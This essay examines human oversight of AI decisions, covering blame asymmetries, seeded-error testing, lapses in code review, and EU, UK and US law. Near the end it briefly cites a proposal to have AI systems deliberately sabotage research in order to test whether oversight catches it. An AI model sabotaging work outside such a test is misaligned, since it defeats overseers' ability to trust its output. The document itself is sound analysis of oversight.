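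If those percentages measure blame, a mistaken override brings about one and a half times as much blame as a mistaken agreement, not three times. The threshold would then be 0.6 before counting any extra writing. But both figures concern a missed illness. A radiologist who wrongly overrides an AI's "normal" result orders an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to end in court. The safest policy for the radiologist is therefore to report an abnormality whenever either the radiologist or the AI suspects one, which exposes patients to more anxiety and further tests. This would help explain why, in the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists recommended more unnecessary scans when the AI's result stayed on file.

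The size of the penalty depends on what else supports the doctor's decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated a 2021 experiment from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* A cancer patient came to harm after receiving either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. American participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7:

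| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors gained 0.42 points when the AI supported their decision, whichever dose they gave. This modest advantage was larger than the 0.29 points they gained from following standard practice when the AI's support was equal. Participants still saw no significant difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice, because a doctor who rejected it lost the AI's support but followed standard practice. German doctors punished disagreement with the AI significantly only when the doctor they were judging gave the nonstandard dose, and German laypeople did so only when the dose was standard.

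A caseworker might be similarly safe overriding the refusal if the manual says back payments are not monthly income. Overriding it because of something the manual doesn't cover, such as a suspicion that two employers' names belong to the same firm, would be riskier.

Evidence of an independent check can also protect someone who overrides an AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment by Bernstein's team, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after it.

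These jurors read that a first look had taken place but not how careful it was, so a hospital could gain the same protection from a two-second first look. AJMC (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether looking twice protects a radiologist when the AI misses the problem. If it doesn't, the practice reduces radiologists' legal risk when they disagree with the AI but not when they wrongly agree with it.

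Telling jurors how often an AI is wrong may reduce blame both for wrongly agreeing with it and for wrongly overriding it. In the first experiment, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants learned how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong. Bernstein says that people also become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict an AI when they know it is fallible. Disclosing error rates may therefore make overriding more attractive, but only if it reduces blame for wrong overrides more than blame for wrong agreement.

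### The cost of finding nothing

A caseworker who checks a decision thoroughly and then agrees with it can also be worse off for having checked, because the check took time and produced no visible result. If the benefits system is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 thorough checks will end this way.

Auditors have the same problem when they follow up an oddity in a company's accounts and find an innocent explanation. In a 2016 study by Joseph Brazel and colleagues, summarised by IFAC (the International Federation of Accountants), supervisors rated these auditors significantly lower than ones whose follow-up uncovered a misstatement. The ratings were lower even when the auditor had kept the supervisor informed, and even when the supervisor had approved the extra work.

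*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) found the same penalty again, and an attempt to reduce it failed. In the benefits office, a supervisor who tells caseworkers to ring the employer whenever a payslip looks odd may still hold it against a caseworker who spends twenty minutes on a call that confirms the system's figure. A rule that demands reasons only for overrides makes this worse, because the record shows an approval that took twenty minutes longer than everyone else's without mentioning the call.

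### Four possible remedies

An office could ask for reasons for both choices, for a random sample of both, or for both only when a lot is at stake. It could also give credit for well-founded checks that find nothing. The table shows the effect of each remedy on 1,000 decisions, assuming the caseworker overrides 49 of them and blame stays at 3 and 1.

| What the office asks for | Threshold for overriding | Reasons written |
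|---|---|---|
| Reasons for overrides only | 0.80 | 49 |
| Reasons for every decision | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| Reasons for a random 5% of decisions | 0.75 | about 50 |
| Reasons for the 10% of claims with the most money at stake | 0.75 | about 100 |
| Credit for well-founded checks, reasons for overrides only | 0.80 | 49 |

None of these brings the threshold near 0.5, because reviewers are still blamed more for a wrong override than for a wrong approval. To change that, supervisors would have to treat both errors as equally serious, and they would have to find out about wrong approvals. The random sample has an advantage here if someone also rechecks the sampled decisions, because this exposes wrong approvals that no claimant has complained about.

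Asking for reasons every time is the most obviously fair of the four options, but at two minutes each, 1,000 reasons take more than 33 hours. Caseworkers who agree with the system nearly all day will soon reuse a standard sentence. Someone in a hurry could also have a language model write a fluent, specific reason in seconds, or paste in the explanation that came with the recommendation. Agreeing would then take almost no effort again, while a caseworker who disagreed would still have to argue against the explanation on the screen.

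A form that asks for evidence against the recommendation is harder to fill in with a stock phrase, but an AI with access to the documents could fill it in too. A supervisor who asks the caseworker about the file in person would learn more, but could do this for only a few files.

That favours the random sample, which requires about as much writing as the present rule. Caseworkers should not know which files are in it until they have decided, or they might check only those. But they would then write their reasons after deciding, when people tend to defend a decision instead of examining it. Any benefit would have to come from their knowing beforehand that the office might pick any file. The office would also receive reasons for only two or three of the 49 overrides, and so lose most of its information about the system's mistakes.

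Requiring reasons only above a certain stake concentrates effort where errors do most harm, but the office has to define the stake by the case, not by the decision. If it requires reasons for every refusal, agreeing with a recommended refusal takes more work than overturning it, which in the model lowers the threshold for overturning to 0.7. An office that worries most about wrong refusals may want this effect, but it should choose it knowingly. Caseworkers can also infer from any limit on the amount which files they can safely neglect, and a small sum can matter a great deal to someone behind on the rent.

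Giving credit for fruitless checks can backfire. North Carolina State University (2021) describes three experiments by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer in which rewarding auditors for a justified check that found nothing could make them less sceptical in later tasks, even when there were warning signs. The researchers think auditors saw the reward as an unexpectedly good result and then avoided risking what they had gained. An office might do better to make such checks routine and set aside time for them, so that nobody needs a reward for doing one. This is a guess, and the failed attempt to remove supervisors' penalty is a reason to doubt it.

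None of the studies described here tests the other three remedies. The case for them rests on the arithmetic and on indirect evidence, such as the greenhouse gas experiment.

### Whether easier overrides would help

All of this assumes that more overrides would improve decisions, which may be false where the AI is better than the reviewer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them chose no better than chance. In the earlier example, where the system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, overriding at every disagreement cut accuracy to 80%.

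A high threshold for overriding can compensate for overconfidence. If caseworkers who feel 80% sure that the system is wrong are right only half the time, a rule that stops them from overriding below 80% blocks roughly those overrides that are more likely to be wrong than right. But this is a coincidence, and the rule gives caseworkers no reason to open the bank statement.

It also restrains good and bad reviewers alike. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes evidence from 62 judges that a minority outperform the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seem to be better at identifying what matters in information the algorithm doesn't use. A caseworker with the same talent loses most from a rule that makes disagreeing harder. The office could give such caseworkers more freedom to override and require a second person to confirm other caseworkers' overrides,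 but it would first have to find out whose overrides are usually right.

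## Testing whether reviewers are really checking

An office can't learn whose overrides are usually right, or hold reviewers accountable for scrutiny, unless it can observe who is checking. Otherwise it will reward whatever it can observe, as Cigna did when it counted the cases its doctors had cleared. Most available measures record something that usually accompanies checking but that a reviewer can often produce without checking.

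### Time, clicks and overrides

Software can record how long a caseworker keeps each file open. A very short time is good evidence of rubber-stamping, since nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of scrutiny, because the caseworker may have left the desk with the file open, or stayed there without paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls and were asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. When their minds had wandered, they were less accurate but took longer to decide that there was no T.

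Time spent on each file is more useful for judging the employer than the reviewer. A caseworker who handles 2,000 files in a 160-hour month has 4.8 minutes for each. If checking a file takes five minutes, the employer already knows that the caseworker can't check them all.

A record of which documents the caseworker opened likewise shows only which ones went unchecked. A caseworker who opened the bank statement may only have clicked on it, or looked without taking much in, as students seem to have done with circuit boards that a robot had already inspected.

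AI assistants make these records even less informative. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using AI to understand the code changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. A caseworker could likewise open the bank statement but read only an AI assistant's summary of it, and the log would still show that the right document was opened. In the same paper, 89% of developers said they verify AI comments on the changes they review, but a log can't show which reviewers do.

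The override rate is the easiest of these measures to fake. A caseworker who knows that managers worry about low rates can overturn a few files at random each week. Two caseworkers with the same rate can also differ completely in skill, as in the earlier example of 1,000 claims. But a rate of zero over a long enough period is still informative. If the system gets 1% of files wrong, a caseworker who reviewed 2,000 files in a month and overrode none almost certainly let through about 20 mistakes.

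### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

An office could hide the system's recommendation until the caseworker has recorded a decision. This shows whether the caseworker can reach a sensible conclusion from the documents alone. If the system refuses 30% of claims, a caseworker who refused 30% at random would agree with it on 58% of files (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A caseworker who read the documents should agree much more often.

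A caseworker could get around this measure by getting a quick answer from another AI tool. The measure also takes up much of the time that the system was meant to save. If the office hid the recommendation on only a tenth of files, caseworkers would see which ones and might make an effort only on those.

A caseworker who first decides correctly could still switch to the AI's wrong answer, as some participants did in the car-pricing experiment. The office would see every changed decision, but it would need to know the right answer to tell a sensible correction from needless deference.

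### Re-reviewing a random sample

In blind re-review, an experienced official decides a random sample of files again from the original documents, without seeing what the system or the caseworker decided. Caseworkers can't easily game this check because they don't know which files the office will choose. But the sample contains very few of the system's mistakes.

If the caseworker with 2,000 files a month uses a system that gets 1% wrong, a 5% sample is 100 files and contains one AI error on average. In about 37% of months, it will contain none. That is too few errors for an office to estimate how often the caseworker catches them.

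If the caseworker's true catch rate is *p* and they face *n* wrong outputs, the 95% margin of error around the measured rate is roughly

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

The table uses a true catch rate of 60%.

| Wrong outputs the caseworker faces | Margin of error | Likely range of the measured catch rate | Months of 5% re-review needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 points | 39% to 81% | 20 |
| 25 | 19 points | 41% to 79% | 25 |
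| 100 | 10 points | 50% to 70% | 100 |
| 400 | 5 points | 55% to 65% | 400 |

Even by redoing all 2,000 files, the official would find only about 20 errors. Ten caseworkers' samples combined would supply ten errors a month. After ten months, that would be enough to measure the team's catch rate to within 10 percentage points, but not any one caseworker's.

Re-review works better for judging overrides. A caseworker who overrides 3% of files makes 60 overrides a month, so the official could re-review all of them with less work than the random sample requires.

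### Planting known mistakes

With seeded errors, the office knows the right answers in advance and chooses how many errors to plant. Planting 25 a month gives it as many wrong outputs in one month as the random sample would in two years, though the margin of error is still 19 points either way. With 100 seeded errors, the margin falls to about 10 points.

As with the system's own errors, a high catch rate shows scrutiny only if the caseworker overrides a much smaller share of ordinary files. When the system is 99% accurate, only about 1% of ordinary files should be overridden, and nearly all overrides beyond that must be mistakes. A caseworker who catches 60% of seeds is checking if they override 3% of ordinary files, but is mostly overturning files indiscriminately if they override 55%.

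Identifying a reviewer who approves decisions without checking them takes far fewer planted errors than grading every reviewer. A caseworker who normally catches 60% of planted errors would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time, so five straight misses are a good reason to look more closely.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a different test, in which auditors pick a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice, without help from AI. In a similar calculation, they find that if a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The proposal is untested. It may suit research projects better than benefits claims, because a caseworker could reread a short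 file just before the meeting, and the auditor would struggle to tell what the caseworker had understood when approving the claim.

The score on seeded errors also depends heavily on which errors the office plants. Participants in the greenhouse gas experiment were far better at spotting misspelt numbers than at spotting mistakes that required knowledge of the reporting rules. An office that planted only obvious mistakes could report a high catch rate while its caseworkers missed most of the serious ones. The planted errors should therefore resemble the mistakes the system is known to make.

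### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have the longest experience with seeded errors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. It records whether the screener spots the weapon and then reveals that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected images.

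Some of the fake images are unrealistic. When 51 screeners rated 600 of them, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the weapon in a bag.

A screener who recognised all the unrealistic images and 60% of the realistic ones would score 74%. The true distortion is probably smaller, because the raters knew that every image contained a fake and were looking for flaws. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose.

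A high score on projected images doesn't guarantee that screeners catch real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report of baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of threats. That figure and the 88% come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how misleading projection is. Still, an office should be wary of relying on a single kind of test.

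Seeding also needs someone to run it properly. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2016 that incomplete and unreliable test data limited how well the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could evaluate its screeners. Some airports had not reported their results. TSA issued new procedures that October and, according to GAO, began sending its regions monthly lists of airports with missing data.

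### Why rare mistakes are easy to miss

People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In the first experiment to examine this, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of an accurate AI system are in the same position because its errors are rare, and they become rarer as the system improves.

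Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary screening. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%.

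The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers, though this would more naturally make them less careful. They also raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27% against 20%, not a statistically significant difference), so part of the improvement may have come from being more willing to report cancer.

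These results complicate the use of seeds. Adding 25 to the caseworker's 2,000 files raises the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 2.2%, and adding 100 raises it to 5.7%. If mistakes become easier to notice as they become more common, a test with many seeds will overstate how many errors the caseworker would catch without the seeds.

That could also be a benefit, if seeds make caseworkers catch more real errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) had students search for a T that appeared in only 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

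In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every extra display contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other one. An office that seeded only miscounted back payments might therefore train its caseworkers to find only that error. Letters are much simpler than benefits files, but the result is still a good reason to vary the seeded errors.

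Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result with images designed to resemble tumours. They compared having two people read every image with having one person read it and using the time saved to add known targets. The participants were not radiologists. Single readers, who knew about the added targets, found more of the real targets than pairs did but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe had hoped to test the method in a clinic but decided they could not recommend it.

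Simpler remedies have done no better. Wolfe's team also tried forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that neither increased detection of rare targets. Disabling the approval button for thirty seconds may therefore achieve very little. Mind wandering may be the reason, since it accounted for most of the effect in most of Dewis and colleagues' analyses, and a delay gives a bored caseworker more time for it.

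Feedback also needs care. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which telling people after every trial whether they were right made them more reluctant to report a rare target. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A caseworker told the result of every re-reviewed file would mostly learn that the system had been right, whereas feedback on seeds is always about a mistake.

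### When AI doubles the workload

At software companies, AI can produce more work than people can check. A developer usually proposes a change to a program in a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before, and AI had written about 90% of them. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

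This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that people were still catching errors. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing it, and He and colleagues point out that the measure misses defects that nobody reverses and code that will be hard to maintain. Human review may have got worse while AI wrote safer code. Automated reviewers could also have caught some of the faults, since the share of pull requests they examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

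The direct evidence on human review is less reassuring. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

An approval without a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to check the change, because there may have been nothing wrong with it. Reviewers also didn't seem to approve AI-written changes without scrutiny. After adjusting for size, these changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. The volume of work is more likely to be the problem, and reviewers can't fix that by being more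 conscientious.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in publicly available code from 224 organisations. Among changes with no detectable AI involvement, the share that a person had reviewed stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level, and to 36% for AI-assisted changes. A manager who tracked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have missed this drop. However, if developers now use more lines of code for the same task, comments per line would fall even if reviewers were just as careful.

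For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries how they decide whether an AI-written change deserves their effort. They wanted a limited change with a clear reason, evidence beyond the automatic tests that it works, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for it later. Without these, the reviewer has to do work that the author skipped. These are self-reports, which may be more flattering than what reviewers actually do. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of actual projects by Duma and colleagues, in which many AI-generated changes received no review and people often steered the AI instead of independently checking its code.

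Deliberately planting faults would test these reviewers more directly than counting reversals. Bodkin and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Chan and colleagues for AI companies to instruct an AI system to sabotage research, for example by interfering with experiments, and see whether their oversight catches it. The proposal focuses on automated oversight, but a company could test its human reviewers the same way, provided it made sure that no fault they missed reached a customer.

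### Making seeds safe and fair

A seeded refusal that takes effect could leave a real claimant without rent money. Evans and colleagues avoided a similar risk by giving their inserted mammograms invented names and numbers and keeping them out of official reports. A benefits office could do the same with copies of old files and make sure the payment system can't act on them. Seeding would still make real claimants wait longer, because 25 seeded files at five minutes each take just over two hours of a caseworker's month.

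Seeds copied from old files that contained real mistakes should also be harder to recognise than invented ones. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted mammogram as out of place, which suggests that convincing seeds are possible. An office could test its own seeds by showing caseworkers a mix of seeded and ordinary files and asking them to pick out the seeded ones. It would need to replace seeds regularly, because colleagues tell each other about them.

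Secret tests may make caseworkers feel that management is trying to trap them, and people may resist an audience they consider illegitimate. But the office can tell caseworkers about the programme and keep secret only which cases are seeded. All 14 radiologists had agreed to take part in the study, although they didn't know which cases were inserted.

How the office uses the results matters as much as keeping the tests secret. Suppose it retrains anyone who catches fewer than half of 25 seeded errors in a month. A caseworker with a true catch rate of 60% would have about a 15% chance of failing each month through bad luck, and an 87% chance of failing at least once in a year. Judging the same person on 100 seeded errors over four months would cut the chance of failing each test to under 2%.

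Bodkin and colleagues go further. If individuals failed their audits, the company would have to stop releasing the work until the people responsible understood it, but the individuals would not be disciplined. In the benefits office, this would mean pausing the system's refusals, or giving each caseworker fewer files, until the team was catching enough of the seeds.

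## When the organisation answers for the review, and what the law requires

Pausing an AI system when reviewers miss too many planted errors makes the organisation bear the consequences of poor review. Some researchers think the organisation should also be accountable for it, rather than the reviewer, because the reviewer did not choose the system, the caseload or what appears on the screen.

### The case against blaming the reviewer

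In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Officials who have real discretion often override an algorithm's good advice and accept its bad advice. The policies that call for meaningful involvement don't define it.

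Green's second complaint is that these policies make bad tools look safe and shift the blame when the tools fail. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies that produced the system and the police chief all blamed the officers, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they were also in what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

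Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the tool. For other uses, an agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the tool is. Green would assume that human review is ineffective until the agency planning to rely on it showed that it works, first in cheap experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan.

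The evidence against human review is slightly more mixed than Green suggests. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But that result also supports the proposal, because it shows that an agency can find out whether its staff catch mistakes.

The legal scholar Johann Laux also wants evidence that oversight works, and would build distrust of the overseers into the institution, much as democracies limit the power of officials. Laux distinguishes people who influence a decision as it is made, such as the caseworker, from people who check it afterwards, such as an auditor. Either may lack the skill or have the wrong incentives. The remedies include rotating auditors so that they don't depend on one client for repeat business, having several people decide together, giving those affected a right of appeal, and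 publishing how well the overseers perform.

Laux acknowledges that these remedies can conflict. An auditor who moves on after a year has less time to learn how the system works. It is also easier to show that reviewers prevent injuries than that they protect people from unfairness, because people disagree about what a fair decision is.

### What a named person adds

Neither proposal by itself ensures that a caseworker reads the bank statement. A benefits office could pass a test in January and still wrongly refuse a woman help with her rent in June because her caseworker did not look at her file. If the office answers only for its average performance, the caseworker has little personal reason to get the woman's case right.

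Jauhiainen (2025), in *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that organisations can make oversight effective by holding overseers accountable. This bachelor's thesis reviews existing literature, and its claim is stronger than the mixed results of experiments with automated advice justify. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, describe a similar argument in law, where liability serves partly to compensate victims and partly to deter others, and an AI system can neither pay nor be deterred. A caseworker can be deterred, although the employer is usually better able to pay.

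Company audits provide some evidence about what happens when a named individual has to answer for the work. For financial years starting from April 2008, British law has required the partner who leads a company's audit to sign the report in their own name on behalf of the accounting firm. Carcello and Li (2013) found signs that audits improved in the early years of the rule. Companies made fewer of the unusual accounting adjustments that can make profits look better, and auditors more often issued qualified reports, in which they state reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose.

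These results could have other causes. The rule arrived during a financial crisis, which affected companies' accounts and how cautious auditors were. A rise in qualified reports is also ambiguous, like a rise in overrides, because partners who fear blame may object more readily without being better at finding problems. The drop in unusual adjustments is stronger evidence of better audits, but it is still indirect.

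American audit firms have had to disclose the lead partner's name since 2017. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared the affected companies with several other groups and found little evidence that audits improved. One possible reason is that American firms give the name in a separate form, while British partners sign the report itself. American partners also already faced inspections and lawsuits, so publishing their names may have added little.

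Audit partners also have much more control than most reviewers of AI decisions. They lead a team, plan the work over weeks or months, and can refuse to sign until the company answers their questions. If naming them has uncertain benefits, naming a caseworker who has a minute per file is unlikely to achieve much.

### Europe's data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

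The organisation answers to data protection authorities, the courts and the person affected for complying with Article 22. A reviewer's involvement can take a decision outside that article. If one click counts as human involvement, the office no longer has to offer the safeguards for automated decisions, and the woman loses them because someone rubber-stamped her refusal.

European regulators have tried to close this loophole. According to Green, their guidance requires that oversight be more than "a token gesture", and that the reviewer consider all the relevant information and have the competence and authority to change the decision. But the woman receives the same letter whether or not her caseworker read the file, so she may never learn that she has grounds to complain.

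Some of the guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. This is risky when the algorithm is accurate, because an office worried about its agreement rate could encourage pointless overrides to lower it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant would have no effective protection, because the agency would not have made the decision and the lender could not explain the score.

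After this ruling, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by putting a person between the score and the refusal. But a court still has to find out how strongly that person relied on the score, and the ruling does not require anyone to ask that person. The case also involved two organisations, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a benefits office that runs its own system and employs its own reviewers.

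The EU is revising the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the European Commission's proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the attempt to weaken the article. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026 that the member states had agreed on their position and would enter negotiations, so the existing Article 22 still applied.

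### The EU AI Act

The AI Act deals with human oversight more directly. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people for jobs, credit or public benefits. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

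Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The benefits office would break this rule if it gave the job to a caseworker who was not allowed to reverse a refusal. But the office could appear to comply if the caseworker had that power and never used it.

Neither article requires anyone to ask the caseworker why they approved a particular refusal. The provider and the deployer answer to regulators for the design of the system and the choice of overseers. Another article lets a person harmed by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, but the deployer could answer without consulting the caseworker.

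Corrêa and colleagues likewise criticise the Act for lacking provisions on how organisations should manage oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many files they get. Skitka's first experiment suggested that awareness may not help much.

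The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Experiments on shared monitoring suggest that the second person will help most if each expects feedback on what they individually caught and missed, but the Act does not require this feedback.

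*Judges-in-the-loop?* considers judges who would oversee the AI systems that advise them. These judges may already have an audience, because a judge usually has to give reasons that a higher court can examine. A caseworker may give reasons only if a claimant appeals. The same text in Article 26 could therefore produce very different accountability for judges and caseworkers.

Competence may also fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that AI is now taking over the practice through which people keep the skills they need for oversight. An office that relied on a caseworker's original training certificate would not notice the decline.

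None of these duties applies yet. The original start date for most high-risk systems was August 2026, but the EU postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, credit or benefits.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.
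- 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities that were already in use before the rules began to apply.

A private lender with an older system may have even longer. The rules will apply to a system in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must meet the 2030 deadline even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments and shows no change to the wording of Articles 14 and 26. However, the Commission can limit how Article 14 applies to some regulated products if other EU laws protect people at least as well. The amendments also weaken a separate duty to train staff about AI. Organisations must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26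 still requires them to choose competent overseers.

The Act also leaves it largely to technical standards to define effective oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers how providers manage quality. The remaining standards could require evidence that reviewers catch errors, which would bring the Act closer to Green's proposal.

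### Britain and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with new rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations have more freedom to make such decisions than under the EU rule, except when they use sensitive information such as health data. In return, they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

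The word "meaningful" makes it harder for an organisation to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a human rubber-stamp them. The ICO, the British regulator, had already written in guidance under the earlier law that a decision could count as automated even if a human had "rubber-stamped" it. But a person who asks for human intervention has already received the decision, and Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask. The Act also doesn't require the second human to work without seeing the first result, so the claimant could get another reviewer who defers to the same system.

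California's privacy agency gives a more detailed definition in its rules on automated decision-making, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing and healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must notify people, tell them on request how the technology was used and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

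The duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, has the authority to change the decision, and analyses the output along with any other relevant information. The last condition comes close to requiring scrutiny. A landlord's employee who reads only the AI's score for a prospective tenant would not meet it, even with full authority to reject the score.

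A business therefore has a reason to improve its reviews, since a genuine review frees it from the other duties. But it is cheaper to write a policy that describes a genuine review and never check whether employees follow it. The rules let the state's regulators investigate but don't require the business to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Doctors and insurance denials

Several American states have passed laws aimed at insurers that let software decide whether treatment is medically necessary. A California law in force since January 2025 reserves that decision for a physician or another qualified health professional, who must consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not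 rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

These rules address what happened at Cigna, where doctors reportedly signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. Even a well-qualified doctor who did that would now break the Arizona rule. But neither law sets a minimum review time or requires the insurer to show that its doctors catch wrong denials. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that large American employers pay for themselves.

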